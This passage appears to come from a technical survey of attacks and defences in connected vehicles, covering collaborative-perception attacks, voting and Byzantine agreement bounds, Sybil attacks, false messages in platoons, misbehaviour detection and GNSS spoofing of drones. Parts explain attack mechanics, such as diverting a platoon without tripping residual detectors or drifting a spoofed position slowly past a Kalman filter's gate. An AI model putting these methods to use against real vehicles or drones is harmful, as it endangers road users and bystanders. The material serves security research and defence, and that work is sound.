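The paper's headline figure of 87.76% comes from MATE with PointPillars, where the attack added 75 percentage points to the rate without an attack. On real recordings it added 27 points, partly because sensor noise interrupted the evidence against the victim and caused more false flags in normal driving. The CAD figure is a weaker measure than the others because it counts every frame in which CAD found a conflict at the object's location, whether or not that conflict pointed to the victim.

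The researchers measured the damage to perception by average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it reports false ones. The largest drop, 6.0 points, came from LUCIA with AttFusion and the altered car. LUCIA flagged the victim in 32.9% of frames in that test, hardly more than the 31.7% without an attack, so extra flags explain little of the loss. The altered car may have damaged the combined picture directly, or LUCIA may have reduced the victim's influence without flagging it.

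In a separate test, the researchers isolated the effect of false blame by deleting only the victim's detection of the object before MATE ran. MATE then flagged the victim in 98% of scenarios, but AP was still 84.5, compared with 87.1 in normal driving. MATE limits the damage by reducing a sender's weight instead of removing the sender. Excluding the victim from every frame lowers AP more, by 4.8 to 10.6 points depending on the perception model.

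These averages cover every object in the scene, including many that several cars can see. The loss matters most when the victim is the only car that can see something important. In scenarios chosen to favour the attacker, AP fell by up to 13 points.

The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers built full-size, unoptimised versions of the hollow shape and the attached panel by hand and scanned them on a closed road with every vehicle stationary. PointPillars missed both from behind but detected both from the side. The optimised versions exist only as 3D prints at 1:35 scale, and nobody has built a full-size version of the altered car, which produced the 87.76% result.

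### TrustReflect and the dilemma it leaves

Liu and colleagues also propose a repair, TrustReflect, in which each car runs the defence on its own data before others judge it. If a region of its own view looks suspicious, the car sends a mask that marks the region as uncertain. The other cars leave that region out of the sender's trust score and keep using the rest of its data. In the tests, a car applied the mask after two consecutive frames of disagreement.

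TrustReflect reduced the attack's success rate by 35% to 100% in relative terms. The rate fell from 50.8% to 0.5% with CAD and from 52.1% to 9.2% with MADE. With MATE and PointPillars, it fell from 87.8% to 28.6%, still three times the 9.5% that remained in normal driving.

An attacker gains nothing by inventing an object and masking it, because the other cars then ignore that part of the data. But a compromised car can leave out a real object and mask the area to avoid a penalty. Liu and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model. Under TrustReflect, an honest car that notices it disagrees with a mistaken majority may also mark its own correct observation as uncertain.

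A defence has to react to small disagreements to detect a lie about one object, and TrustFlip exploits this sensitivity. ROBOSAC is not very sensitive to small disagreements, so it rarely excluded the victim, but it also rarely detects a lie about a single object. LUCIA became harder to fool when the researchers averaged its features over larger areas, but the averaging also removed evidence it needs to detect real attacks.

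SABER reduces false alarms in ordinary traffic but may still face this dilemma. It keeps a separate trust score for each combination of sender and object, and the lowest score limits trust in the sender, so a hundred correct reports cannot hide one persistent lie. SABER uses distance and duration to tell honest mistakes from lies, because most honest errors in its data were brief and involved objects more than 50 metres away. TrustFlip's objects were within 40 metres and stayed there, so the victim's honest error would look like an attack. SABER's main experiments cover forged and deleted objects, not physical ones like TrustFlip's.

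### What counting votes can guarantee

Suppose n cars report the distance to the same obstacle and f of them lie. If n is at least 2f + 1, the median falls within the range of the honest reports. Fewer than half the reports are false, so at least one honest report is at or above the median and at least one is at or below it.

If two of five cars lie, the reports might be 19, 20, 21, 100 and 100 metres. The median is 21, which an honest car reported. If three lie, the reports might be 20, 21, 100, 100 and 100 metres. The median is then 100, and the reports alone don't show which group is lying.

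The count includes only cars that can see the obstacle. If a lorry hides the obstacle from two of the three honest cars, the two liars outnumber the one honest car that can still see it, even though most cars on the road are honest. The SABER paper notes that when only one honest car can observe an object, a dispute between equally trusted senders may remain unresolved.

Cars sometimes also need to agree with one another, for example on which enters an intersection first, and a lying car can tell different cars different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) proved that without signatures, n participants, f of them liars, can be sure of reaching agreement only if n is at least 3f + 1.

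In a group of three cars, one liar is enough to prevent agreement. Car A tells car B to go, but car C tells B that A said to wait. Either C is misreporting A's message or A sent B and C different messages, and B cannot tell which. The same bound applies even if the cars only need to agree approximately.

Signatures remove this ambiguity, because C would have to show a message signed by A that says "wait". Lamport and colleagues showed that with unforgeable signatures, honest participants can agree on what a sender said, however many others lie. V2X messages carry signatures, so cars that forward the signed originals can use this result, though they may still agree on a false report.

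Without signatures, the number of messages also grows quickly. The 1982 algorithm needs 156 messages (6 + 30 + 120) to settle one car's value among seven cars, up to two of which may lie.

In these examples, every participant can hear every other. In a larger network, agreement also depends on how the participants are linked. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) gives the classical condition for exact agreement: n must be at least 3f + 1, and the network's connectivity must be at least 2f + 1. The second requirement means that any two participants are joined by at least 2f + 1 paths with no intermediate participant in common.

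In simpler algorithms, each car repeatedly averages its neighbours' values with its own. In a common version, W-MSR, the car discards up to f of the highest values above its own and up to f of the lowest below it before each average. The car needs no map of the network, but it can discard honest reports.

Suppose ten honest cars estimate a distance of 20 metres and ten others, also honest, estimate 30. Each car receives reports from every car in its own group and from exactly one car in the other. If the algorithm allows for one liar, every car discards its only report from the other group, and the two groups never agree, even though ten separate paths connect any two cars.

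*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) therefore uses a stricter property than connectivity. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of its members, at least one group has a member with r or more links outside that group. W-MSR works with up to f liars among each car's neighbours if the network is (2f + 1)-robust.

Five cars that all hear one another form a 3-robust network, which guarantees success against one liar. If each liar has to send everyone the same value, as in a radio broadcast, the five cars can handle two liars but not three. This follows from the exact condition for that case, which *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) gives.

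| Five cars that all hear one another | Two liars | Three liars |
|---|---|---|
| Median stays within the honest range | Yes | No, needs 7 cars |
| W-MSR, each liar sends everyone the same value | Yes | No |
| Agreement without signatures, liars can send different values | No, needs 7 cars | No, needs 10 cars |
| Agreement on what a sender said, with signatures | Yes | Yes |

### One car with many votes

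All these bounds assume that each vote comes from a separate participant. In a Sybil attack, one participant appears under many identities. If three honest cars face one attacker with four identities, the attacker supplies four of the seven reports and controls the median.

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Road vehicles can have such an authority, but a car that always used the same identity would be easy to track, so cars carry several certified pseudonyms. *Detecting Sybil Attacks using Proofs of Work and Location in VANETs* (2019) describes how a dishonest car can use these pseudonyms at the same time to imitate several vehicles and create a false traffic jam.

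One defence relies on all the identities travelling in the same vehicle. In the 2019 scheme, roadside units issue proofs that a car was nearby, and a series of these proofs forms a route. Pseudonyms from one vehicle have overlapping routes. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) adds signatures so that an attacker cannot claim another car's route. Both schemes need roadside units. Real cars in a queue also follow similar routes, so overlap alone doesn't prove an attack.

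The radio signal can also help reveal false identities. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) assumes that all of an attacker's false identities transmit through one physical radio chip. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) describes how a receiver can measure the directions from which a signal arrives. Messages from one transmitter have very similar directional patterns, even when sent under different names.

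Each measurement gives an uncertain trust value between 0 and 1, with values above one half suggesting a genuine sender. Receivers collect these values for a period before exchanging data, and the attackers' effect on the result shrinks exponentially with the length of that period. If the values are right on average, honest participants can reach agreement even when the number of attackers exceeds the classical limit of half the network's connectivity.

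The radio method can detect that ten supposed cars are one transmitter, but not that a real car with one identity and one radio is sending a false report.

### Replacing the majority with the previous frame

Yu and colleagues designed their defence, pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI), to work even if most of the cars, including the receiver, are compromised. If the new detections differ too much from the last accepted frame, PRBI splits the cars into two groups, combines the data within each group and compares each result with that frame. Every car in a group that passes this comparison gets a credit.

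The share of passed checks also gives an estimate of the number of attackers. Five cars can form 31 non-empty groups. If three cars are attackers, only three of those groups, or 9.7%, contain no attacker. For k attackers, Yu and colleagues approximate this share as 2^(−k), so they estimate k as log₂(1/η), where η is the observed share of passes. In their random-group test with three attackers, 10.3% of checks passed, which gives k ≈ 3.3, or 3 after rounding down.

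PRBI then puts the most suspicious cars in one group and the rest, which it presumes honest, in another. If its estimate of k is too low, at least one attacker remains in the presumed-honest group, so both groups fail and PRBI raises the estimate. If the estimate is high enough, the presumed-honest group passes and PRBI lowers it. PRBI repeats this until the estimate settles.

In tests with five cars, PRBI identified every attacker, even when four of the cars were malicious. It needed an average of 2.5 extra checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. In one test, two attackers reduced AP from 80.7 to 17.0, and PRBI raised it back to 68.9. A car using only its own sensors scored 56.4, so sharing data still helped.

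PRBI also excludes honest cars. With two attackers among five cars, it misclassified 6% of the honest ones in the main test and between 4% and 11% with other settings. It sorted five cars within about four frames, but took about 100 frames to sort 15 cars and up to 500 to sort 20, which is about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds at ten frames a second. Until it finishes, PRBI uses data only from cars that have already passed a check, so an honest car may have to wait before its data is used.

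The method's main weakness is that it assumes the first frame is reliable. If that frame already contains an attacker's version of the scene, honest cars may fail the comparison while the attacker passes. PRBI also assumes that no group containing an attacker passes, which is true only if every attack causes a large change.

A targeted attack may not trigger PRBI, because one altered object barely changes the similarity of a busy scene, and PRBI reacts only when similarity falls below 0.35. A simulation in the SABER paper suggests that such an attack can still be dangerous, since continuously hiding a single oncoming vehicle from a car turning left caused a collision. Yu and colleagues, however, argue that an attack that leaves the similarity high has not seriously affected perception. PRBI would probably not exclude TrustFlip's victim, but for the same reason it would miss many lies about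 one object.

### Can a car's own sensors settle the dispute?

A car can use its own sensors as a final check on other cars' data because the sensors are independent of that data. This check works best where the car has a clear view. The car has good reason to reject a reported vehicle if its lidar shows open ground at that position, and it can keep its own detection of a vehicle that the others leave out. The victim car in TrustFlip shows that a clear view does not always protect against an attack.

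In a blind spot, the receiver has nothing to compare a report with. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *GCP* that a simple comparison can mistake a true report from a blind spot for an attack. They also show that an attacker can locate the victim's blind spots from the data the victim shares.

Their defence, GCP, gives less weight to disagreements where the receiver's own detections are uncertain. It also checks whether the movement of objects in those areas looks natural over recent frames. Against the blind-spot attack, GCP's AP was 6% to 13% higher than that of four other defences. Against conventional attacks, the advantage was less than 1%. The movement check can expose an object that jumps or flickers, but an invented car that moves smoothly would be much harder to detect.

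A receiver can still limit the harm by treating warnings differently from reports that the road is clear. It can slow down when another car reports a pedestrian behind a parked van, even though it cannot confirm the report, and decline to speed up when another car reports that a hidden road is clear. An attacker could then cause unnecessary braking but would find it harder to cause a collision. However, the receiver gives up some of the benefit of sharing, such as a faster turn at a blind corner.

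Many blind spots are temporary, so the receiver can often check a report later. A car travelling at 15 metres per second reaches a point 45 metres ahead in three seconds and will usually see what is there before then. It can then adjust its trust in the sender, unless the object has moved away. This check comes too late for the original decision, but it uses direct observation instead of a vote.

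## False messages in a vehicle platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio, which reduces air drag and fits more vehicles on the road. Ordinary adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car ahead, usually by radar, and adjusts speed to keep it. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also uses the speed and acceleration that the car ahead reports. Radar detects braking only after the gap has begun to close, but the car ahead can report it as soon as it starts. This lets the follower safely drive closer, but it also means the follower acts on the message before its own sensors can confirm it.

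### What a false acceleration does to the gap

A common CACC law, which Vyas and Dey (2025), in *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks*, also use, is

u = kp·e + kd·ė + a.

Here u is the acceleration the follower commands, e is the actual gap minus the desired gap, ė is the rate at which e changes, and a is the acceleration the car ahead reports. The gains kp and kd set how strongly the follower corrects the gap. In this example, e and ė come from the follower's radar, and only a comes by radio.

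If the car ahead holds its speed but falsely reports 0.5 m/s², the follower speeds up and the gap shrinks. As e becomes negative, the first term calls for braking. The gap settles when the two cars are travelling at the same speed again, so both u and ė are zero:

0 = kp·e + 0.5, which gives e = −0.5/kp.

With kp = 0.1 per s², e is −5 metres, so the gap gradually shrinks from the desired 15 metres to 10. If kd is about 0.63 per second, just enough to prevent overshoot, the gap closes by about 4 metres in the first ten seconds, and the follower is never more than 0.6 m/s faster than the car ahead.

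A constant false report of size b shifts the gap by b/kp, so the radar measurement limits the damage. In this example, the gap would close completely only if b reached 1.5 m/s². A designer could cap reports at a lower value, but the car would then respond more slowly to real acceleration. Raising the gain kp also limits the error. Vyas and Dey use 0.7, which would reduce the 5-metre error to 0.7 metres, but a higher gain makes the car react more sharply to noise in its own radar.

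The limit is looser if the follower takes more of its data from the radio. If it calculates ė from the reported speed, as in Vyas and Dey's model, an error of 1 m/s in that speed shifts the gap by kd/kp metres, which is 6.3 metres with the gains in the example. If it also calculates the gap from reported positions, radar no longer limits the error.

### When a lie grows down the line

A constant false value mainly disturbs the first gap. Once the first follower has settled, it drives at a steady speed and accurately reports zero acceleration, so the cars behind it return to their normal gaps. An oscillating false value keeps the first follower speeding up and slowing down. Whether these swings shrink or grow down the line depends on string stability. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) notes that commercial adaptive cruise control is not necessarily string stable.

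How much a disturbance shrinks as it passes down the platoon depends largely on how the platoon defines the desired gap. Vyas and Dey use a fixed 5 metres plus the distance a car covers in a time gap h of 0.6 seconds. In their model, if messages arrive without delay, each car's acceleration swings 1/√(1 + (hω)²) times as much as that of the car ahead, where ω is 2π divided by the period of the oscillation. For a ten-second period the factor is 0.94, so about half the disturbance remains after ten cars.

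If the platoon instead keeps a constant distance at every speed and each car's drivetrain responds with a lag τ, every oscillation with ω below √(2kd/τ) grows under the same control law. With a lag of 0.4 seconds and the gains in the example, every oscillation with a period longer than about 3.5 seconds grows.

Suppose an attacker reports an acceleration that swings smoothly between +0.5 and −0.5 m/s² every ten seconds. The first follower's acceleration swings by 0.47 m/s² either way, and each car behind it increases the swing by 18%. Ten cars behind the first follower, the swing reaches about 2.5 m/s², even though every car between that one and the attacker has reported its own movement truthfully.

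Some designers accept this growth in exchange for shorter gaps. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026), overshoots are expected to increase along the platoon, and the rate of increase determines how many vehicles it can contain. When vehicles keep a time gap instead of a fixed distance, the growth can depend on the gap's length. In simulations of aggressive driving for *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), disturbances grew along the line with a gap of 0.2 seconds but not with gaps above 0.4 seconds.

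Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, simulated six attacks on cars with adaptive cruise control on a ring road. Electric cars had smaller swings in speed and spacing than combustion cars and recovered faster.

### What a certificate proves

In the United States, a car signs each V2X message with a secret key and attaches a certificate showing that the key belongs to an enrolled vehicle. *Secure Automated and Autonomous Systems* (Abdo, 2022), a dissertation at the University of California, Riverside, describes the Security Credential Management System, which issues these certificates. To prevent tracking, cars use pseudonym certificates and replace them after anywhere from five minutes to a few days.

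An enrolled car, or an attacker who controls one, can still sign a message that reports a false acceleration. An attacker can also relay another car's genuine message while it is still valid, which makes a distant car seem to be within radio range. The system's designers planned to revoke the certificates of vehicles that misbehave, but Abdo found that they had not yet defined how to identify those vehicles.

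Abdo reviewed the code of a published platoon protocol and used a simulator to test four attacks that the certificates would not stop. In each attack, the attacker lied in the messages that cars use to arrange manoeuvres, such as merging two platoons, and the cars acted on the claim without checking an important fact.

| Attack | Fact the cars did not check | Effect in simulated traffic |
|---|---|---|
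| Merge over a long distance | How far away the other platoon was | A platoon sped up to catch up, which increased speed differences and left less time to avoid a collision |
| False obstacle | Whether the obstacle existed | A platoon stopped from 60 mph, and average speed and traffic flow fell |
| Merge across lanes | Which lane the other platoon was in | A fast platoon slowed to match a slower one in another lane, and traffic flow fell steeply |
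| Platoon takeover | Whether the platoon ahead existed | The attacker became leader, and both safety and traffic flow worsened |

The traffic simulation covered six miles of motorway, with about a quarter of the vehicles in platoons. In a separate run, an attacker who had taken over a platoon swerved out of the lane without warning, and the followers crashed. The protocol left safe spacing to the leader, so the followers had not been keeping a safe distance themselves. In the earlier example, radar could limit the false acceleration only because the control law always included the measured gap.

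Abdo's proposed defence uses roadside units with cameras as a second source of information. Before a manoeuvre, a unit checks that the vehicles are at the positions given in their messages, while the platoon holds its speed or slows down. In simulation, this prevented most of the harm from the three attacks that involved merging. The false obstacle still had a small effect because the platoon slowed down while it waited for the check. The simulation favoured the defence, since every point on the road was within range of a roadside unit and the cameras had errors of only about 2 metres.

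### Diverting a platoon without raising an alarm

An attacker may prefer to take control of a platoon without anyone noticing. In *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons*, Eslami and Pirani (2025) worked out when an attacker can make cars follow a false leader without triggering the cars' anomaly detectors.

Each follower in the model calculates a residual by adding up the differences between its own position, speed and acceleration and those its neighbours report, after allowing for the intended spacing. A residual near zero means that the follower is in formation with the reported positions, whether or not those positions are true. If an attacker changes all the leader's reports in the same way, the followers move into formation behind the leader's false position, and their residuals return to zero.

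Eslami and Pirani simulated a leader and four followers spaced 20 metres apart, with each car exchanging data with the two nearest cars on either side. The real leader drove at about 20 m/s and the false one at 10 m/s. What the attacker could achieve depended on which links were open to attack:

- If the attacker could alter every link from the leader, all four followers slowed down to follow the false leader. The attacker needed to know the leader's true state and which links came from it, but nothing about how the cars were built.
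- If the leader's links were secure, the attacker could divert only the third and fourth followers, which do not hear the leader directly. This required altering every link between those two cars and the rest, in both directions. The attacker could also divert the fourth follower alone.
- No attack could divert the first two followers without detection while the leader's links were secure.

Residuals rise even without an attack while a platoon is getting into formation. When the leader's links were secure, the first two followers could detect an attack that began after the platoon had settled, but not one that began while it was forming.

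The control law can limit the attacker further. One of the two controllers in the study has fixed gains, chosen for the strongest acceleration the real leader may command. The false leader had to stay within the same limit to avoid detection. An attacker who exceeded it could still divert the cars, but the residuals showed that something was wrong.

These results apply to a detector that compares a car's state only with radio reports. A radar on the first follower would show the real leader pulling away by 10 metres every second. Radars on the other three followers would show nothing unusual, because the gaps between followers would stay at 20 metres.

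The model also omits message signatures, which would expose changes made in transit. An attacker who controlled the leader's computer could still carry out the first attack with valid signatures. The second attack would be harder, because the second follower's broadcasts would have to seem true to the first follower and false to the cars behind.

Eslami and Pirani suggest encrypting the leader's state, changing the communication links from time to time and designing residuals that distinguish attacks from normal manoeuvring. They also suggest adding links so that cars can discard outlying reports, as in the W-MSR method described earlier, which works only if some reports are accurate. *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) tested a similar rule on seven simulated vehicles with the same false offset on every link, so no report was accurate.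 The paper's alternative estimates the false part of each link's data separately and subtracts it, but this works only for attacks that satisfy the method's assumptions. The test used a constant offset that began smoothly.

### From a false message to a collision

Studies of platoons usually involve a few cars in a line. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of city traffic in which false messages change how cars move, and those movements change the messages the cars send next. The paper's attack library contains 76 types in nine groups, including false speeds, false accelerations, replayed messages and invented vehicles.

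The team ran the same hour of traffic eleven times: once without attacks, once with each of the nine groups alone and once with all nine combined. Each run had 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers. Another 150 honest vehicles could change speed in response to messages, using software for following another car, reacting to emergency braking and avoiding collisions at intersections. Message security was off, so the results show what happens after a car accepts a false message, not how easily an attacker could get one accepted.

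False reports of speed and forward motion had the clearest effect. Collisions rose from 66 without an attack to 105. In 17 of those, at least one of the cars was acting on a false message at the time. In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s. The car behind it accelerated from almost zero and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 m/s.

In the other nine attack runs, the number of collisions changed by between −6 and +10. If collisions were independent, chance alone would typically move a count of 66 by about eight, so these differences are weak evidence that the attacks had any effect. The team also used only one traffic scenario and one set of random seeds. Near misses were more informative. False vehicle dimensions left the number of collisions at 66, but encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to a collision rose from 794 to 861.

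The baseline of 66 collisions in an hour of traffic without any attack is high. The simulator normally prevents a car from driving too fast for the gap ahead, but the team disabled this check whenever the message-based software was controlling a car. The results therefore apply to cars that give messages priority over their own sensors. A car with working radar and automatic braking would probably not have hit the stationary vehicle.

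The simulation also showed that the effect of a false message can spread through accurate ones. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating at 1.9 m/s², and a legitimate car behind it began to move. That car then accurately reported its own movement, so a check on its message would have found nothing wrong. About a second after the first car had reacted, a second legitimate car received this report and accelerated from rest.

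### Checking messages against physics

Misbehaviour detection looks for false content in messages that have valid signatures. The simplest methods are plausibility checks. A speed check compares a car's reported speed with the distance between its successive reported positions. It would have detected the stationary car that claimed to be travelling at 46 m/s. A range check rejects a reported position that is too far away for the radio signal to have reached the receiver.

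The same reasoning applies to the false acceleration in the platoon. A car that really accelerated at 0.5 m/s² for ten seconds would gain 5 m/s, and the following car's radar would show whether it had. The oscillating false acceleration is harder to detect because the speed it implies differs from the true speed by only about 0.8 m/s either way.

To compare such checks fairly, van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, published a labelled dataset of simulated messages. It contains 225 simulations of 100 seconds each, with between 35 and 519 vehicles, of which roughly 10%, 20% or 30% are attackers. The attackers use five kinds of false position:

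- a fixed point on the map
- the true position plus a fixed offset
- a random point anywhere in the area
- a random point near the car
- a position that stops changing, as if the car had stopped

The range and speed checks detected different attacks. For example, a fixed offset passes the speed check because it shifts every reported position by the same amount, but the shifted positions may be outside radio range, which the range check can detect.

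Van der Heijden and colleagues say that the dataset cannot represent all possible attacks, and that it tests detection but not response. Its messages are already recorded, so a car that brakes after detecting a false one cannot change what happens next. The position errors are also large, with a fixed offset of about 290 metres, compared with the half-metre shifts that PosePert used against collaborative perception. The original logs contain position and speed but no acceleration, so they could not include the false report in the platoon example.

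Later versions added more attacks. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) used a version with 19 attack types and labelled each message by comparing the transmitted values with the true ones. This is reliable in a simulation, where the true values are known, but real traffic has no record of them.

In that version, 30% of the vehicles misbehave, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be on the road. Suppose a detector flags 95% of dishonest vehicles and 5% of honest ones. If 30% of vehicles are dishonest, 89% of the flagged vehicles are dishonest. If only one vehicle in a thousand is dishonest, that figure falls to about 2%.

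### A detector trained by reinforcement learning

A detector can also learn to recognise false messages. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, trained one on an extended version of VeReMi. It uses a series of messages and its own earlier decisions to classify the sender's behaviour as genuine or false. Training rewarded correct answers and penalised errors, with a larger penalty for a missed attack than for a false alarm.

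The researchers compared it with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most attacks and most of its alarms are correct. They also removed some of the data at random, because real radio links lose messages and sensors fail.

| False behaviour | Reinforcement learning, complete data | Reinforcement learning, 20% missing | XGBoost, complete data | XGBoost, 20% missing |
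|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Constant position offset | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The reinforcement-learning detector did better than XGBoost on complete data in all five comparisons. With 20% of the data missing at random, XGBoost was slightly ahead in two of the five. When the gaps followed a pattern, as they might when a building blocks the signal, the reinforcement-learning detector lost much less accuracy than XGBoost.

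XGBoost did better, however, when an attacker exploited the gaps. Sedar and Kalalas filled the missing entries with values chosen to resemble normal data, using only the average and spread of each type of measurement. This attack evaded the reinforcement-learning detector in 58% to 78% of attempts, but XGBoost in at most 35%. The reinforcement-learning detector's overall accuracy was still between 88% and 93%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Sedar and Kalalas attribute the weakness to the detector's reliance on patterns over time, which also helps it cope with ordinary gaps.

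A second attack suppressed complete data and replaced it with misleading values. The reinforcement-learning detector did better against this attack. Its F1 score fell gradually from 1.00 to 0.93, while XGBoost's dropped from 0.98 to 0.83 once the attack passed a certain strength. Both attack tests used only the random-speed behaviour, which is the easiest in the table to detect with complete data.

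A high score on a labelled dataset therefore shows that a detector recognises the kinds of false messages in that dataset, but does not measure how well it would detect a new kind. The evasion test makes this clear, because the underlying behaviour was already in the dataset and only the way of hiding it was new.

### Controllers that learn to resist

A learned controller can also reduce the effect of false data without first identifying which source is false. In an early example, Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, trained a car-following policy against a learning attacker. The car estimated the speed of the car ahead from its camera, its radar, a roadside sensor and the other car's radio reports. At each step, the policy set the weight given to each source, while the attacker chose how large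 an error to add to each source's reading, up to a limit between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s per source.

When the attacker could falsify only the radio reports, the policy learned to rely more on the other sources, even though the radio reports were normally the most accurate. The extra spacing error disappeared within 100 seconds. When the attacker could falsify all four sources, the gap moved about 10 metres from its safe value, because no choice of weights could remove the error.

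Vyas and Dey instead kept the CACC law and used reinforcement learning to train a second controller that adds a correction to the law's command. The attacker added 10 m/s² to the reported acceleration and falsified the battery current measurement. The follower came dangerously close to the car ahead without the correction, but the gap stayed close to normal when it was applied. The correction worked against false accelerations of up to 15 m/s², at which point it had already reached its limit of −10 m/s².

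Few road cars can accelerate at even 10 m/s², so a simple limit on accepted values would block most of these false reports. Small errors are a harder test, and training gave the controller little reason to correct them, because it received full reward whenever the gap was within 1 metre of the desired value. With kp = 0.7, a false report of 0.7 m/s² shifts the gap by 1 metre, so the controller could ignore anything smaller without losing reward.

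The defence also depends on information that the attacker cannot tamper with. To detect an attack, the follower compares its measured motion with a prediction based on an internal model of the car ahead. Vyas and Dey assume that this model supplies the other car's true speed and acceleration. In their simulation, the leader follows a prescribed speed profile, but on a road, a follower would not know in advance when the car ahead was going to brake, which is why it needs the messages.

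Other learned controllers from 2025 address unreliable communication. In *DCT-MARL*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained platoon vehicles to cope with delays and lost messages by accounting for past delays and changing which vehicles exchange data. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), sharing positions and speeds reduced the rate at which a safety filter overrode the learned policy from 18.7% to 11.4%. Policies trained with varying delays also remained stable on physical vehicles. This training prepares a policy for old or missing data, but not necessarily for false messages, which can arrive on time and complete.

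## False satellite positions and drone swarms

A car in a platoon can check a false message against its own radar, but a small drone in open air often has nothing comparable to check its satellite position against. In a swarm, the drone also sends that position to the other drones, which use it to steer.

### How a receiver finds its position

In global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and Europe's Galileo, each satellite broadcasts a navigation message, which gives its orbit and the time, on top of a spreading code, a long sequence of pulses. The receiver already has a copy of this code and shifts it until it lines up with the incoming one. The size of the shift gives the signal's travel time, about 67 milliseconds for a satellite 20,000 kilometres away.

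Multiplying the travel time by the speed of light gives the distance. But the receiver's clock is never exact, and an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 metres. The measured distance to satellite i, or pseudorange, is therefore

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b,

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the receiver's clock error. Three coordinates and one clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

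Civil GPS codes are public, so anyone with suitable radio equipment can generate them. The genuine signals are also extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a stronger false signal can easily take over a receiver, as Beckendorf (2026) notes in *Defeating Satellite Spoofing With Galileo's Encryption*. Received radio power falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 620 metres from the receiver is about 32,000 times closer than a GPS satellite, so with similar antennas it needs only about a billionth of the satellite's power to produce an equally strong signal.

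The European Space Agency's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of deliberate interference. Jamming floods the receiver with noise until it can no longer calculate a position. Spoofing feeds it imitation signals, so it calculates a wrong one. In a rebroadcasting attack, also called meaconing, the attacker captures genuine signals and retransmits them from another location. A Norwegian air ambulance pilot quoted in the agency's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* (2025) considers spoofing worse than jamming, because the crew sees its position move and cannot tell whether the aircraft or the signal is the cause.

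A single spoofing transmitter can mislead every receiver in its range. All its false signals come from one antenna, so a receiver d metres away measures every false distance as d metres longer. Because the extra length is the same for every satellite, the receiver attributes it to an error in its own clock. Two drones 50 metres apart will therefore calculate the same false position but slightly different times. Rebroadcasting captured signals has a similar effect, except that every receiver calculates the position of the antenna that captured them. Drones that compare positions could treat identical results as evidence of an attack.

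Jamming can also disable many machines at once. In 2018, 46 drones fell during a show in Hong Kong, causing about HK$1 million in damage. Press reports attributed the incident to GPS jamming.

Jamming and spoofing are reported daily in many regions, especially in or near conflict zones, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (September 2026). A year earlier, ESA had estimated that a GNSS outage in Europe would cost billions of euros a day. Many of those affected by interference are bystanders. In *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation, presents a Finnish study of jamming recorded in eastern Estonia, where electronic warfare interferes with civilian navigation. In November 2026, the foundation also relayed a Defence Blog report that jamming had hit almost all of NATO's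 eastern flank in one day.

### Why a slow drift gets through

Most drones combine GNSS with an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Some add a barometer, a magnetic compass or a camera that estimates movement from successive images. The inertial unit reacts quickly and needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 18 metres after a minute. GNSS readings are noisier from moment to moment, but their normal errors do not accumulate.

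A Kalman filter, like the one that tracked cars in the PosePert tests, combines the two. Its prediction comes from the inertial data, and in one dimension each GNSS reading corrects it as follows:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction).

The gain K sets how far the filter moves its estimate towards the reading. If the discrepancy in the brackets exceeds a limit, the filter discards the reading.

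Take a filter with a gain of 0.2, a limit of 9 metres and one update per second, on a drone that is standing still. If an attacker suddenly shifts the GNSS position by 30 metres, the discrepancy is 30 metres and the filter rejects the reading. If the attacker instead shifts it by an extra 0.5 metres every second, the first discrepancy is only half a metre. Each correction removes a fifth of the discrepancy, and the next second adds another 0.5 metres. The discrepancy stops growing when the two amounts are equal:

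0.2 × discrepancy = 0.5, which gives 2.5 metres.

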